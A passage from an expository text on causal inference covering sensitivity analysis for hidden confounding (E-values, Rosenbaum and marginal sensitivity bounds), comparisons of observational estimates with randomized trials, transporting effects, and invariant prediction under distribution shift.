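Doctors can judge whether any of these rows is realistic. The direction of the imbalance also matters, because if frail patients were more likely to get the drug, the true benefit would be larger than 7 points.

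### The E-value

The product rule assumes a single yes-or-no factor with the same effect in both arms. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, avoid this by using ratios and considering the worst case. Let R₁ be the largest ratio by which the hidden factor changes the risk of death, and R₂ the largest ratio by which any level of it is more common in one arm than in the other, both after adjustment for the measured covariates. The hidden factor can then change the observed risk ratio by at most

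B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1).

In the hospital, the risk of death is 26% without the drug and 19% with it, a ratio (RR) of 1.37. The E-value is the strength that would just explain this ratio if R₁ and R₂ were equal. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.37 + √(1.37 × 0.37) ≈ 2.08.

A hidden factor that doubled the risk of death and was twice as common among the untreated could therefore account for almost the entire benefit. If one ratio is larger, the other can be smaller. Chemaitelly and colleagues cite a study in which people who couldn't bathe without help were 13 times as likely to die. A factor that strong could account for the hospital's entire result if it were only 1.4 times as common among the untreated.

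VanderWeele and Ding recommend also reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For the hospital, the 95% interval for the risk ratio is about 1.07 to 1.75, and the E-value for 1.07 is only 1.35. Much weaker confounding could therefore make the result compatible with no effect.

Their examples concern breastfeeding. In one study, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones, which gives an E-value of 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the confidence limit closer to 1. For childhood leukaemia, the risk ratio was 0.80 in favour of breastfeeding, and the corresponding E-values were 1.8 and 1.4. The leukaemia result had a p-value below 0.001, but modest confounding could explain it.

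VanderWeele and Ding wanted every observational study of causal effects to report an E-value or another sensitivity analysis. Critics object that this encourages mechanical reporting, because anyone can calculate an E-value in seconds and call it reassuring without naming a possible confounder. The E-value also adds no information beyond the risk ratio and its confidence interval.

VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, concede the last point but reply that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They compare two studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with lower confidence limits of 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would regard the two as similar, but the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49. They also stress that no E-value is large in every context. An E-value of 2 is better evidence when the outcome is death from any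 cause than when it is suicide, for which known risk factors have ratios of 5 or even 10. If several strong confounders are missing, they advise looking for better data, because a combined ratio of 5 may be quite plausible.

These replies justify the calculation better than they justify how people use it. An E-value of 2.08 means little unless it is compared with the effect of a specific suspected confounder, such as frailty or kidney disease. It can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes the least favourable distribution of the hidden factor, and a rare factor would cause less bias.

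### Limits on the odds of treatment

Other methods limit only how strongly a hidden factor affects who gets treated, and allow it to predict death perfectly. Paul Rosenbaum's bounds assume that two patients with the same covariates differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ (gamma), where Γ = 1 means no hidden bias.

Suppose a group of hospitals matches 800 pairs of severe patients, one treated and one untreated. In 400 pairs exactly one patient died, and in 240 of those it was the untreated one. If the drug did nothing, the expected number would be 200 without hidden bias, but could be as high as 400 × Γ / (1 + Γ) with it, which is 240 when Γ = 1.5. Allowing for chance, the result stops being statistically significant at the one-sided 5% level when Γ is about 1.26.

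The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, compares a patient with the average patient who has the same covariates, rather than with one other patient. It assumes that knowing a potential outcome in addition to the covariates would change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ (lambda). For the hospital, the share of untreated severe patients who would have died on the drug must then be between 40% divided by Λ and 40% times Λ, and a similar limit applies to the share who would have survived. Applying these limits to both treatments and both kinds of patient gives a range for the average effect, before allowing for chance.

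| Λ | Smallest benefit | Largest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 points | 7 points |
| 1.2 | 3.0 points | 10.8 points |
| 1.5 | −1.5 points (harm) | 14.8 points |
| 2 | −6.4 points (harm) | 19.0 points |

The range first includes zero when Λ is about 1.39. In the records, 80% of severe patients got the drug. With a Λ of 1.39, an individual severe patient's chance of getting it could be anywhere from 74% to 85%, depending on things that only the doctor saw. It would take only a little hidden information to reach zero, but that information would have to be related to patients' prospects in the worst possible way.

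Gutman and colleagues apply the same idea to software that recommends treatments. If the range for a given kind of patient includes both benefit and harm, the software should make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

### Using measured confounders as a yardstick

It is hard to judge whether 1.39 is large. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, make this easier by comparing the hidden confounder with measured ones. Their method works with ordinary regression and measures a confounder's strength by the share of variation it explains. It makes no assumptions about the hidden confounder's distribution and covers several confounders acting together.

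A regression of death on treatment and severity estimates the hospital's benefit at 7 points, with a standard error of 3. The robustness value is 7.1%. A hidden confounder that explained equal shares of the remaining variation in treatment and death would have to explain at least 7.1% of each to reduce the estimate to zero. If it explained less of one, it would have to explain more of the other.

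Severity explains 35% of the variation in treatment and 13% of the variation in death that treatment does not explain. A hidden confounder one-third as strong in both respects could shift the estimate by 7.2 points and erase the benefit. The analyst can ask the doctors whether frailty matters a third as much as severity when they choose a treatment. They are much more likely to answer this usefully than a question about odds ratios.

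The comparison needs care when measured and hidden confounders are related, as severity and frailty probably are. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods for judging omitted variables can give wrong conclusions about robustness in this situation. The comparison also proves very little if the measured covariate is unimportant, for example if it shows that a hidden factor would have to be ten times as important as eye colour to change the result.

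### The order of the checks and when to stop

Analysts should run as many checks as possible before looking at the estimated effect, because someone who has already seen a result they like can usually find a reason to dismiss a failed test.

| Step | Check | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interview the doctors, draw the graph and check overlap | The records lack an important confounder and any good proxy for it, or contain too few comparable patients |
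| 2 | Run the whole analysis on made-up treatments | The intervals miss zero much more than 5% of the time |
| 3 | Run the negative controls, with limits fixed in advance | An association exceeds the limit and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| 4 | Compare hospitals, or compare the records with a trial, if possible | A clear conflict that differences between the populations don't explain |
| 5 | Estimate the effect and run the sensitivity analysis | A confounder that the doctors consider realistic would reverse the decision |

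If step 2 fails, researchers need to fix the program. Gutman and colleagues call the other failures exit points, where researchers should redefine the question, find better data or give up. Trying new covariates until a negative control passes is a poor alternative, because the control is then no longer an independent check. Bots and colleagues ask researchers who reject a data source because of failed negative controls to publish that result, so that others can examine the decision.

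A large enough effect can survive a failed check, as the Qatari vaccine result probably does, but the hospital's 7-point estimate has much less room for error. If the doctors say that frailty influences them even a third as much as severity, the analysis should stop at step 5. The hospital would then have a good reason to run a trial, but not to give the drug to everyone.

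## How well observational estimates have matched randomized experiments

If the hospital runs a trial, it will also learn how far off the estimate from its records was. Researchers have made this comparison for many other treatments. They take the effect measured in a randomized trial and compare it with an estimate that uses people who went untreated for reasons other than random assignment. The two nearly agree in some cases, but in others the error is several times as large as the effect.

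### LaLonde's test

The best-known comparison is the economist Robert LaLonde's 1986 paper, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. It used data from the National Supported Work program, which in the 1970s gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects and used a lottery to decide who got a place. The men were mostly former addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews LaLonde's study and the work that followed it.

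LaLonde had data on 297 trained men and 425 men who had lost the lottery. In 1978 the trained men earned $886 more on average, in 1982 dollars. LaLonde then replaced the men who had lost the lottery with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (15,922 men) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (2,490 men), and tried the standard methods of the time.

| Method | Lottery losers | Current Population Survey | Panel Study |
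|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $886 | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| Adjust for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Compare growth in earnings since 1975 | $847 | $1,714 | $425 |
| Adjust for all recorded variables, including 1975 earnings | $662 | −$805 | −$1,228 |

The trained men had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the surveys, so the regressions had to extrapolate a long way. Comparing growth in earnings at least gave a positive estimate. But tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to help LaLonde choose between the models, so an analyst without the trial could have reported almost any row of the table.

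The trial's estimate has a standard error of $476, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to $1,800. That uncertainty is too small to explain an error of $9,000, but it makes it hard to rank methods whose estimates are within a few hundred dollars of the trial's.

### A success that did not last

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba's *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (1999) seemed to show how observational data could reproduce a trial's result. They reanalyzed LaLonde's data, keeping only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record. This left 185 of the 297 trained men, and in this subset training raised earnings by $1,794 in the trial. They then used propensity scores to discard men from the survey data who did not resemble the trained men. Their estimates came close to the trial's, and they attributed the match to discarding the dissimilar men.

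Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, including double machine learning. With the Current Population Survey, the estimates were again close to the trial's result. After they removed the men without good matches, the trial's effect for the remaining men was $1,911, and all the estimates were near it. With the Panel Study, the same procedure left a group for whom the trial's effect was $306. Every estimate for this group was negative, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure that the estimates really differed from the trial's effect. Most estimates were also negative in LaLonde's larger sample of men, which has no data on 1974 earnings. Imbens and Xu conclude that the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's subset with the Current Population Survey is probably an outlier.

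Even there, large errors in opposite directions had mostly cancelled out in the average. When Imbens and Xu estimated a separate effect for each trained man's characteristics, the trial data gave effects between −$236 and $3,817. The survey data gave effects between −$5,667 and $7,102, and over a quarter of the men appeared to have lost money from the training.

An analyst without a trial could have detected a possible problem with a negative control. Training that started after 1975 can't have changed earnings in 1975, yet every method estimated a large negative "effect" on them in both surveys. This test is not conclusive, because it requires leaving 1975 earnings out of the covariates. It may fail only because those earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis does adjust for. The test failed even in the case where the main estimate was about right, but an analyst would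 have needed the trial's result to know that the estimate was right.

### Tax records for a whole country

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, studied job training again with far more data. They linked records of 105,216 people in training programs to income tax records covering 327 million Americans who were adults at some point between 1999 and 2025. Using data on non-participants, they trained gradient-boosted trees to predict a person's future earnings from work history, industry, demographics and neighbourhood. This method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A participant's "digital twin" is the resulting estimate of what that person would have earned without the program. The researchers combined these predictions with a propensity model through double machine learning, and compared the results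 with 37 trials of 24 programs from 2000 to 2019.

The observational estimates had a root mean squared error, a measure that gives the most weight to the largest errors, comparable to that of the trials themselves. It was 60% lower than with the simpler statistical models used in earlier work.

An earlier version of the study gives some idea of the amounts in dollars. In lecture slides from June 2026, Chetty (2026), in *Policies to Increase Economic Mobility*, reported results from exact matching instead of double machine learning. Each participant's twins were all the people of the same age, sex, race and state who had been in the same twentieth of the earnings distribution in each of the three years before the program. For programs in 13 cities, the matching estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the trials. The typical error was about $1,270, compared with roughly $3,500 to $3,600 for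 two models like LaLonde's. (For scale, a trial of one of the programs, Year Up, found a gain of about $9,000 a year.)

One of those two models used 16,000 people for comparison and the other used 9 million, yet their errors were almost the same because the models were too simple to benefit from more data. More data did help with matching, because with 170 million people to choose from, the researchers could find someone who matched on every variable.

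The correlation of 0.97 is less informative than the dollar error, because estimates that were all exactly $3,000 too high would have a correlation of 1 with the truth. Even if the estimates were comparable to these trials, a large trial would still do better, because a larger sample reduces chance error, which is most of a trial's error, but not bias from hidden confounders.

The paper discloses that Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, an organization that invests in training programs using methods built on this work. The tax records are confidential, so outsiders can't download them and look for flaws in the result, as economists have done with LaLonde's data for decades. Both facts make an independent replication more valuable, though neither is evidence of an error.

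### From testing for bias to measuring it

LaLonde's successors mostly used trials to test whether ignorability held. Chetty and colleagues assume that it may fail, since tax records do not show how motivated someone is, and ask how large the resulting bias usually is. Each trial then supplies one noisy measurement. The difference between an observational estimate and a trial estimate is the bias plus the chance errors of both, so if these are unrelated,

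variance of the differences = variance of the bias + variance due to chance.

Suppose that across many programs the differences average zero and have a standard deviation of $1,500, and that chance alone would produce a standard deviation of $1,200. The standard deviation of the bias is then

√(1,500² − 1,200²) = $900.

For a new program with no trial, an estimated gain of $3,000 with a standard error of $500 gives a usual 95% interval of about $2,000 to $4,000. Allowing for bias raises the standard deviation to √(500² + 900²) ≈ $1,030 and widens the interval to about $1,000 to $5,000. Unlimited data on the new program would narrow it only to about $1,200 to $4,800.

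This approach assumes that the new program's bias resembles those already measured, rather than that it is zero. That assumption is weaker, and an analyst can improve on it by collecting more trials, but it may still be false. Programs that agree to a trial may be unusual, and fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 American job training programs have been through one. Chetty also used matching to estimate that a nursing degree at Dallas College raises earnings by $34,000. The trials tested job training and employment programs, so they may be a poor guide to the bias in that estimate. The chart also covers only graduates, which leaves out students who started the degree and dropped out.

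The same approach gave much less encouraging results in international development. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *How Biased are Observational Methods in Practice?*, used trials in which some people did not take up the treatment that the lottery assigned to them. The lottery provides the benchmark, and comparing people who took the treatment with people who didn't provides the observational estimate. The bias averaged zero across trials but varied widely, so an observational estimate for a single program could still be far off.

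In a later version covering 44 trials, *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024) widened the confidence intervals to allow for this. Even an observational study of unlimited size could then reliably detect only effects of more than 0.3 standard deviations. They concluded that such studies are uninformative about many programs that have important effects. The two results are compatible because the spread of the bias depends on the data and the kind of program, and few development researchers have data comparable to the American tax records.

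### Drug trials and insurance claims

In medicine, the largest project of this kind is RCT-DUPLICATE. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials with American insurance claims, using the target trial approach described earlier. The correlation between the trial results and the claims-based estimates was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

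Close emulation was impossible when, for example, patients in the trial started the drug in hospital, where claims don't show individual drugs, or when the trial made patients stop their existing medication at the start. A claims study of patients who start the drug after going home may be free of confounding and still disagree with the trial, because it estimates a different effect. The researchers separated close emulations from the rest after seeing the results, so the split is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance.

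About two-thirds of the estimates from claims data fell inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. The benchmark for this share should be lower than 95%, because both estimates vary by chance. If two flawless trials of the same size tested the same drug, the second trial's estimate would fall inside the first trial's interval only about 83% of the time.

### Advertising on Facebook

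Advertising should be a favourable case for observational estimates, because a platform knows a lot about its users and uses software to choose who sees each advertisement. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in late 2019 and early 2020. The median experiment had 7.3 million users. Each experiment randomly withheld an advertisement from a control group, which gives the true effect. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who didn't happen to see it.

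They had over 5,000 features for each user, including age, interests, recent purchases or visits, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They used deep learning for the outcome and propensity models. The figures below are median lifts. Lift is the percentage by which an advertisement increases an outcome among the people who see it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
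|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was much better than matching but still overstated the median lift by a factor of three to five. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an advertisement. To model who sees it, an analyst would need to know which auctions the advertisement entered, which it won, and what data the system had about the user at that moment. Large platforms run billions of auctions a day and usually don't keep this information.

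The methods did better when campaigns left more users unexposed, which made the comparison group larger. They also did better when campaigns targeted new customers instead of people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and when few people would have bought the product without the ad.

### What separates the successes from the failures

A long record of past outcomes seems to help most when those outcomes are stable. People's earnings over the last three years are a good guide to their earnings next year, and also reflect much of what leads them into a training program, such as a lost job. Imbens and Xu describe a study of lottery players that had six years of earlier earnings and easily passed its negative control test. In LaLonde's data, the methods did worse when 1974 earnings were missing. The Facebook data also included outcomes from the previous 30 days, but last month's purchases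 are a poor guide to whether someone will buy a particular sofa this week. They also do not show whether the person will be online this week, which affects the chance of both seeing the advertisement and buying.

Knowing what determined who was treated can make up for this. Gordon and colleagues describe a study by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system and so had the details of every auction. The method's estimate of the advertisement's effect was accurate when checked against an experiment. Facebook's data were richer in almost every other way, but they lacked the variables that determined who saw which ads.

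Small effects are also harder to estimate. Suppose 1,000 of the people who see an advertisement would have bought the product anyway and another 50 buy because of it, a lift of 5%. If a model predicts that only 847 would have bought anyway, the estimated lift is 24%, which is what double machine learning gave for the median campaign. A 15% error in the prediction makes the estimated lift almost five times too large. Now suppose a training program raises earnings from $30,000 to $39,000. Underestimating earnings without the program by 15% gives an estimated gain of $13,500 instead of $9,000. That is a serious error, but it wouldn't change the conclusion that the program works.

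Closely matched definitions, which mattered so much in RCT-DUPLICATE, are not enough unless the other conditions also hold. At Facebook, the observational estimates did not match the experimental ones, even though both used the same advertisement, users and measure of sales.

Comparisons made after the trial's result is known are somewhat suspect, because an analyst can keep adjusting the method until its estimate matches. Hernán's reanalysis of hormone therapy, described earlier, would have been more convincing if it had come before the trial. An analyst who applies one method to dozens of trials has much less room to adjust it this way. The 37 job training trials and the 663 advertising experiments are therefore better evidence than another success with LaLonde's 185 men, even though the two sets support opposite conclusions.

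This is only mildly encouraging for the hospital. Its records contain severity but no long history of each patient's health, and nobody has compared estimates from records like these with trials of similar drugs. The hospital therefore has no measured distribution of bias to add to its 7-point estimate.

### Carrying an estimate to another population

Even a correct estimate describes only the people and the program it came from. The usual way to carry it elsewhere is to keep the effect for each kind of person and change the weights:

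effect in the new population = Σₓ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] × P(X = x in the new population).

The drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 severe patients and 5 per 100 mild ones. If 70% of a second hospital's patients are severe, the formula predicts that the drug will prevent 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 5 = 8.5 deaths per 100 patients there, compared with 7 at the first hospital. But suppose the second hospital is the one from the earlier example, which gives 90% of its severe patients half a dose, and that this lowers the average benefit among severe patients to 2 deaths prevented per 100. The drug then prevents only 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 = 2.9 deaths per 100 patients. Adjusting for severity moved the prediction in the wrong direction, even though the first hospital's estimate and the arithmetic were correct.

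The formula allows for covariate shift, a change in the mix of people. Like the earlier comparison with a small trial, it assumes transportability, which rules out conditional shift, a change in how similar people respond. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this assumption with two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The projects included 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The researchers used the full results from one site and only the covariates (such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology) from another to predict the second site's results.

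Jin and colleagues' prediction intervals missed the second site's result too often, and adjusting for the covariates did not fix this. Every experiment was randomized and every laboratory followed the same instructions, so neither confounding nor an obvious change in the treatment can explain the misses. They also cite Lu and others' study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

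When Jin and colleagues put covariate shift and conditional shift on a standard scale, the conditional shift was often no larger than the covariate shift. Sites whose participants differ more in measured covariates are therefore likely to differ more in unmeasured ways too. Intervals that used this pattern contained the second site's result about as often as they should, and they were much narrower than intervals based on the worst case. The pattern may hold only when sites differ in many small, random ways. Jin and colleagues warn against relying on it when, for example, one study recruits university students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

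Chetty and colleagues found that the effect of a single job training program also differed substantially between locations and years, and that earnings rose most in programs that placed more participants in the jobs they had trained for. In the June slides, the correlation between Year Up's placement rate and its estimated effect, across sites and years, was 0.65. This is only an association, but it suggests that the program itself may differ as much as the people in it. Reweighting by age and education will not correct for differences in the program.

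A city choosing a training program may therefore have to decide between a randomized trial from another city and an observational estimate from its own residents. Suppose the observational bias has a standard deviation of $900, as in the example above, and the program's true effect varies between cities with a standard deviation of $2,000. A perfect trial in one other city would typically miss the local effect by √2 × 2,000 ≈ $2,800, so the local estimate is better. If the standard deviation between cities were only $400, the trial would typically miss by about $570, and the city should use the trial.

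## Which relationships a model can rely on when the data distribution changes

Moving a prediction model to a new hospital raises much the same problem as moving an estimated effect there. The patients may differ, and their characteristics may relate differently to their outcomes. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Whether a shift harms the model depends on which part of the causal graph changed.

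### Types of shift

Write X for the features and Y for the outcome that the model predicts.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Something acts on X, and X causes Y |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Something acts on Y, and Y causes X |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Nothing in particular | The process that produces Y from X changes, or a hidden cause of both does |

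Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have an infection, and a test is positive for 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. Then 18% of patients test positive, and half of those are infected. If the infection spreads to 20% of patients, 26% test positive, and 69% of those are infected. In this example of label shift, the test's error rates stay the same, but P(Y given X), the probability of infection given the test result, changes.

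Now suppose X is recent contact with a contagious person. At first, 18% of patients have had contact, and half of those are infected. If the share with contact rises to 26%, that is covariate shift, and the risk after contact is still 50%. The old records and the change in X are the same in both cases, but the hospital should now predict 69% if Y causes X and 50% if X causes Y.

If an unrecorded variable affects both X and Y, the types of shift are harder to separate. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out that a change in such a variable can produce every type at once.

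Data collection can also create misleading patterns. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Suppose the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent. Words about horror will then predict a high rating in the training data, but not in reviews of ordinary horror films.

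### The invariance claim

Causal relationships have a reputation for surviving shifts. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the economist Trygve Haavelmo was the first to formalize the reason. Suppose an equation Y = f(C, e) produces the outcome, where C stands for its direct causes among the features and e for everything else that affects it. This equation is Y's mechanism. The claim has three conditions:

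1. The data include all direct causes of Y, except for influences in e that are independent of C.
2. Y's mechanism stays the same, including the distribution of e.
3. The shift acts only on the features. It may change their values, their spread or the equations that produce them.

P(Y given C) is then the same in every setting, because it depends only on f and e. The causal predictor, the mean of Y given C, therefore has the same squared error for any given value of C in every setting. In a linear model, it also has the smallest worst-case error if shifts can be arbitrarily strong, because the error of any predictor that gives weight to another feature, or the wrong weight to a cause, grows without limit as that variable shifts further.

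The first condition implies ignorability, because the potential outcome Y(c) is f(c, e), so if e is independent of C, all the potential outcomes are too. A hidden cause of both Y and one of the features breaks this condition. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that ignorability plays the same role as Pearl's rules for causal graphs, since both specify which conditional distributions stay the same under an intervention.

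Weaker assumptions are enough if only one feature will shift. If only the hospital's treatment policy changes, for instance, ignorability for treatment given severity is enough, as in the earlier example of treating everyone. Using the model at a second hospital also requires the risks themselves to be transportable, not just the drug's effect.

### When an effect predicts better than a cause

The claim is about the worst case, and a causal predictor can be much less accurate in ordinary cases. Suppose X₁ measures how serious an infection is, Y is the patient's temperature and X₂ is a thermometer reading, all measured from their averages in convenient units:

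Y = X₁ + e and X₂ = Y + v.

X₁ and e each have a variance of 1, and v, the thermometer's error, has a variance of 0.25. The causal predictor uses X₁ alone and has a mean squared error of 1. The best predictor from both features is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.2, so the thermometer reading improves the prediction even though it is an effect of the temperature.

The two-feature predictor's error is 0.2e − 0.8v, so its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64 × Var(v), which rises as the thermometers get worse. It reaches 1, the causal predictor's mean squared error, when Var(v) is 1.5, six times its training value. The causal predictor is better only beyond that point.

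| Change in the new setting | Error of 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ | Error of X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 |
| Variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Variance of v rises to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of v rises to 4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Thermometer is stuck at 10 | 65.6 | 1 |
| Y's mechanism becomes Y = 2X₁ + e | 0.24 | 2 |

In the last row, the infection has become more dangerous, which violates the second condition. The causal predictor's error doubles, but the thermometer still works.

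The second row shows that a relationship can be invariant without being purely causal. If only X₁ shifts, the relationship between Y and both features together stays the same. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses skin cancer as an example. One symptom may look different across populations with different skin tones, while another looks the same. A model can then safely use the second symptom together with the causes of the cancer, and will probably predict better than one that uses only the causes.

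*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves that, for any set of features whose relationship to Y is invariant, the mean of Y given those features has the smallest worst-case squared error over all settings that share this relationship. Using more features can increase the worst-case error, as *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows with an example of a stable predictor that has a larger worst-case error than one using fewer features.

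### When a hidden cause shifts

Suppose X is how much people exercise, Y is a fitness score and U is their general health, which nobody records:

X = U + noise and Y = X + U.

The noise has a variance of 1. One more unit of exercise raises the score by 1, but healthier people both exercise more and score higher. Ignorability fails because Y(x) = x + U, and U is related to X. A regression of Y on X has the slope

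1 + Var(U) / (Var(U) + 1).

The slope of fitness on exercise is 1.5 in a town where U has a variance of 1, and 1.8 in a town where the variance is 4. Exercise causes fitness, and its effect is the same in both towns, but the statistical relationship between exercise and fitness changes with the variance of U.

Using the true effect makes the predictions worse in both towns. In the first town, the predictor 1.5X has an error of 0.5, while X, which uses the correct slope of 1, has an error of 1. In the second town, their errors are 1.25 and 4. The correct slope predicts better only when someone intervenes on exercise. If a programme made everyone in the first town do 10 units of exercise, the error of X would still be 1, but the error of 1.5X would be 26.

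### Invariant causal prediction

An analyst who has data from several settings but no causal graph can search for relationships that stay the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether a regression of Y on those features has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every setting.
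3. Discard the sets that fail the test.
4. Report only the features that belong to all the remaining sets.

Suppose hospital A has the original numbers from the thermometer example. In hospital B, X₁ has a variance of 4 and the thermometer's error has a variance of 0.5.

| Features used | Best predictor and its error, hospital A | Best predictor and its error, hospital B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
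| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | Discard |
| X₁ | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 | Keep |
| X₂ | 0.89X₂, error 0.22 | 0.91X₂, error 0.45 | Discard |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, error 0.2 | 0.33X₁ + 0.67X₂, error 0.33 | Discard |

With enough patients, the algorithm returns X₁, which is correct. Peters and colleagues prove that, with tests at the 5% level, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning any feature that is not a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, every feature returned belongs to that set.

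The algorithm often reports no features. If the hospitals differed only in their thermometers, temperatures would vary equally in both. The empty set would then pass the test, and because it contains no features, the algorithm would report none. The same happens with data from a single setting. The analyst also can't define the settings by Y or anything Y affects. Patients can be grouped by year of admission, but not by length of stay if a high temperature prolongs the stay.

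Hidden causes are another problem. In the exercise example, both the empty set and X fail the test, which at least shows that an assumption is wrong. Peters and colleagues describe an extension that allows for some hidden causes, but it is much harder to compute. Even the basic search is slow when there are many features, since 30 features have over a billion possible subsets. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) replaces the search with an optimization procedure and proves that the procedure finds the causal model under certain conditions.

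### Invariant risk minimization

Testing sets of features makes little sense for photographs, because individual pixels don't cause anything interesting. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, and then fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is an unreliable cue.

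Their method, invariant risk minimization, has a neural network learn its own features. It looks for features such that one and the same final predictor is the best possible in every training setting. The practical version trains a model Φ to minimize

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the model's error in setting e, w is a number that multiplies its output, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the slope is not zero, rescaling the output would improve the predictions in that setting, so the model is not optimal there. The predictor 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ has a slope of 0 in hospital A but 0.32 in hospital B. For X₁ alone, the slope is 0 in both.

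Arjovsky and colleagues show that training for the worst setting in the data amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the errors in the training settings, so the resulting model still relies on the thermometer. Their method also allows e to vary more in some settings than in others. Invariant causal prediction rejects even the true causes when e varies in this way.

But other predictors can also have a penalty of zero, such as 0.08X₁ + 0.86X₂ (with rounded weights) in the two hospitals. Its errors are 0.21 and 0.40, while X₁ has an error of 1 in both, so invariant risk minimization would choose it, although it relies almost entirely on the thermometer. In a hospital where v has a variance of 4, its error would be about 3. Its error nearly doubles between A and B, which is a warning, but the penalty does not depend on the size of the errors. Data from more hospitals would help. For two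 features and a model with a single output, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than three sufficiently different settings.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies such failures in a model of classification. When everything is linear, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more training settings than features with an unstable relationship to the outcome. With fewer settings, some predictor that relies on unstable features also satisfies the invariance requirement and has a lower training error. Images probably have far more unstable features than there are training settings available.

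Their result for nonlinear models is worse. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features on cases like those in training and all features on other cases. Almost all training cases are of the first kind, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different setting, however, the predictor acts like an ordinary model on nearly every case, and if the unstable relationships reverse, it is almost always wrong. The same argument applies to several later methods, including some that penalize differences in error between settings. The theorem shows that these objectives can't rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that training would find it. In one artificial test by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method did learn to rely mostly on the shapes of digits instead of their misleading colours.

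Developers sometimes know what a model should ignore, such as a film's genre. Veitch and colleagues show that the right way to enforce this depends on the direction of causation. When a model predicts a reviewer's star rating from the text of the review, the rating influences the text. If fans of romantic films give higher ratings, a good model's predictions will differ between genres, but they should not do so among reviews with the same rating. When a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, the text influences the outcome. If the model should ignore the review's tone, and a hidden factor links tone to the helpfulness votes, its predictions should be unrelated to tone overall. These requirements generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information.

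### Anchor regression

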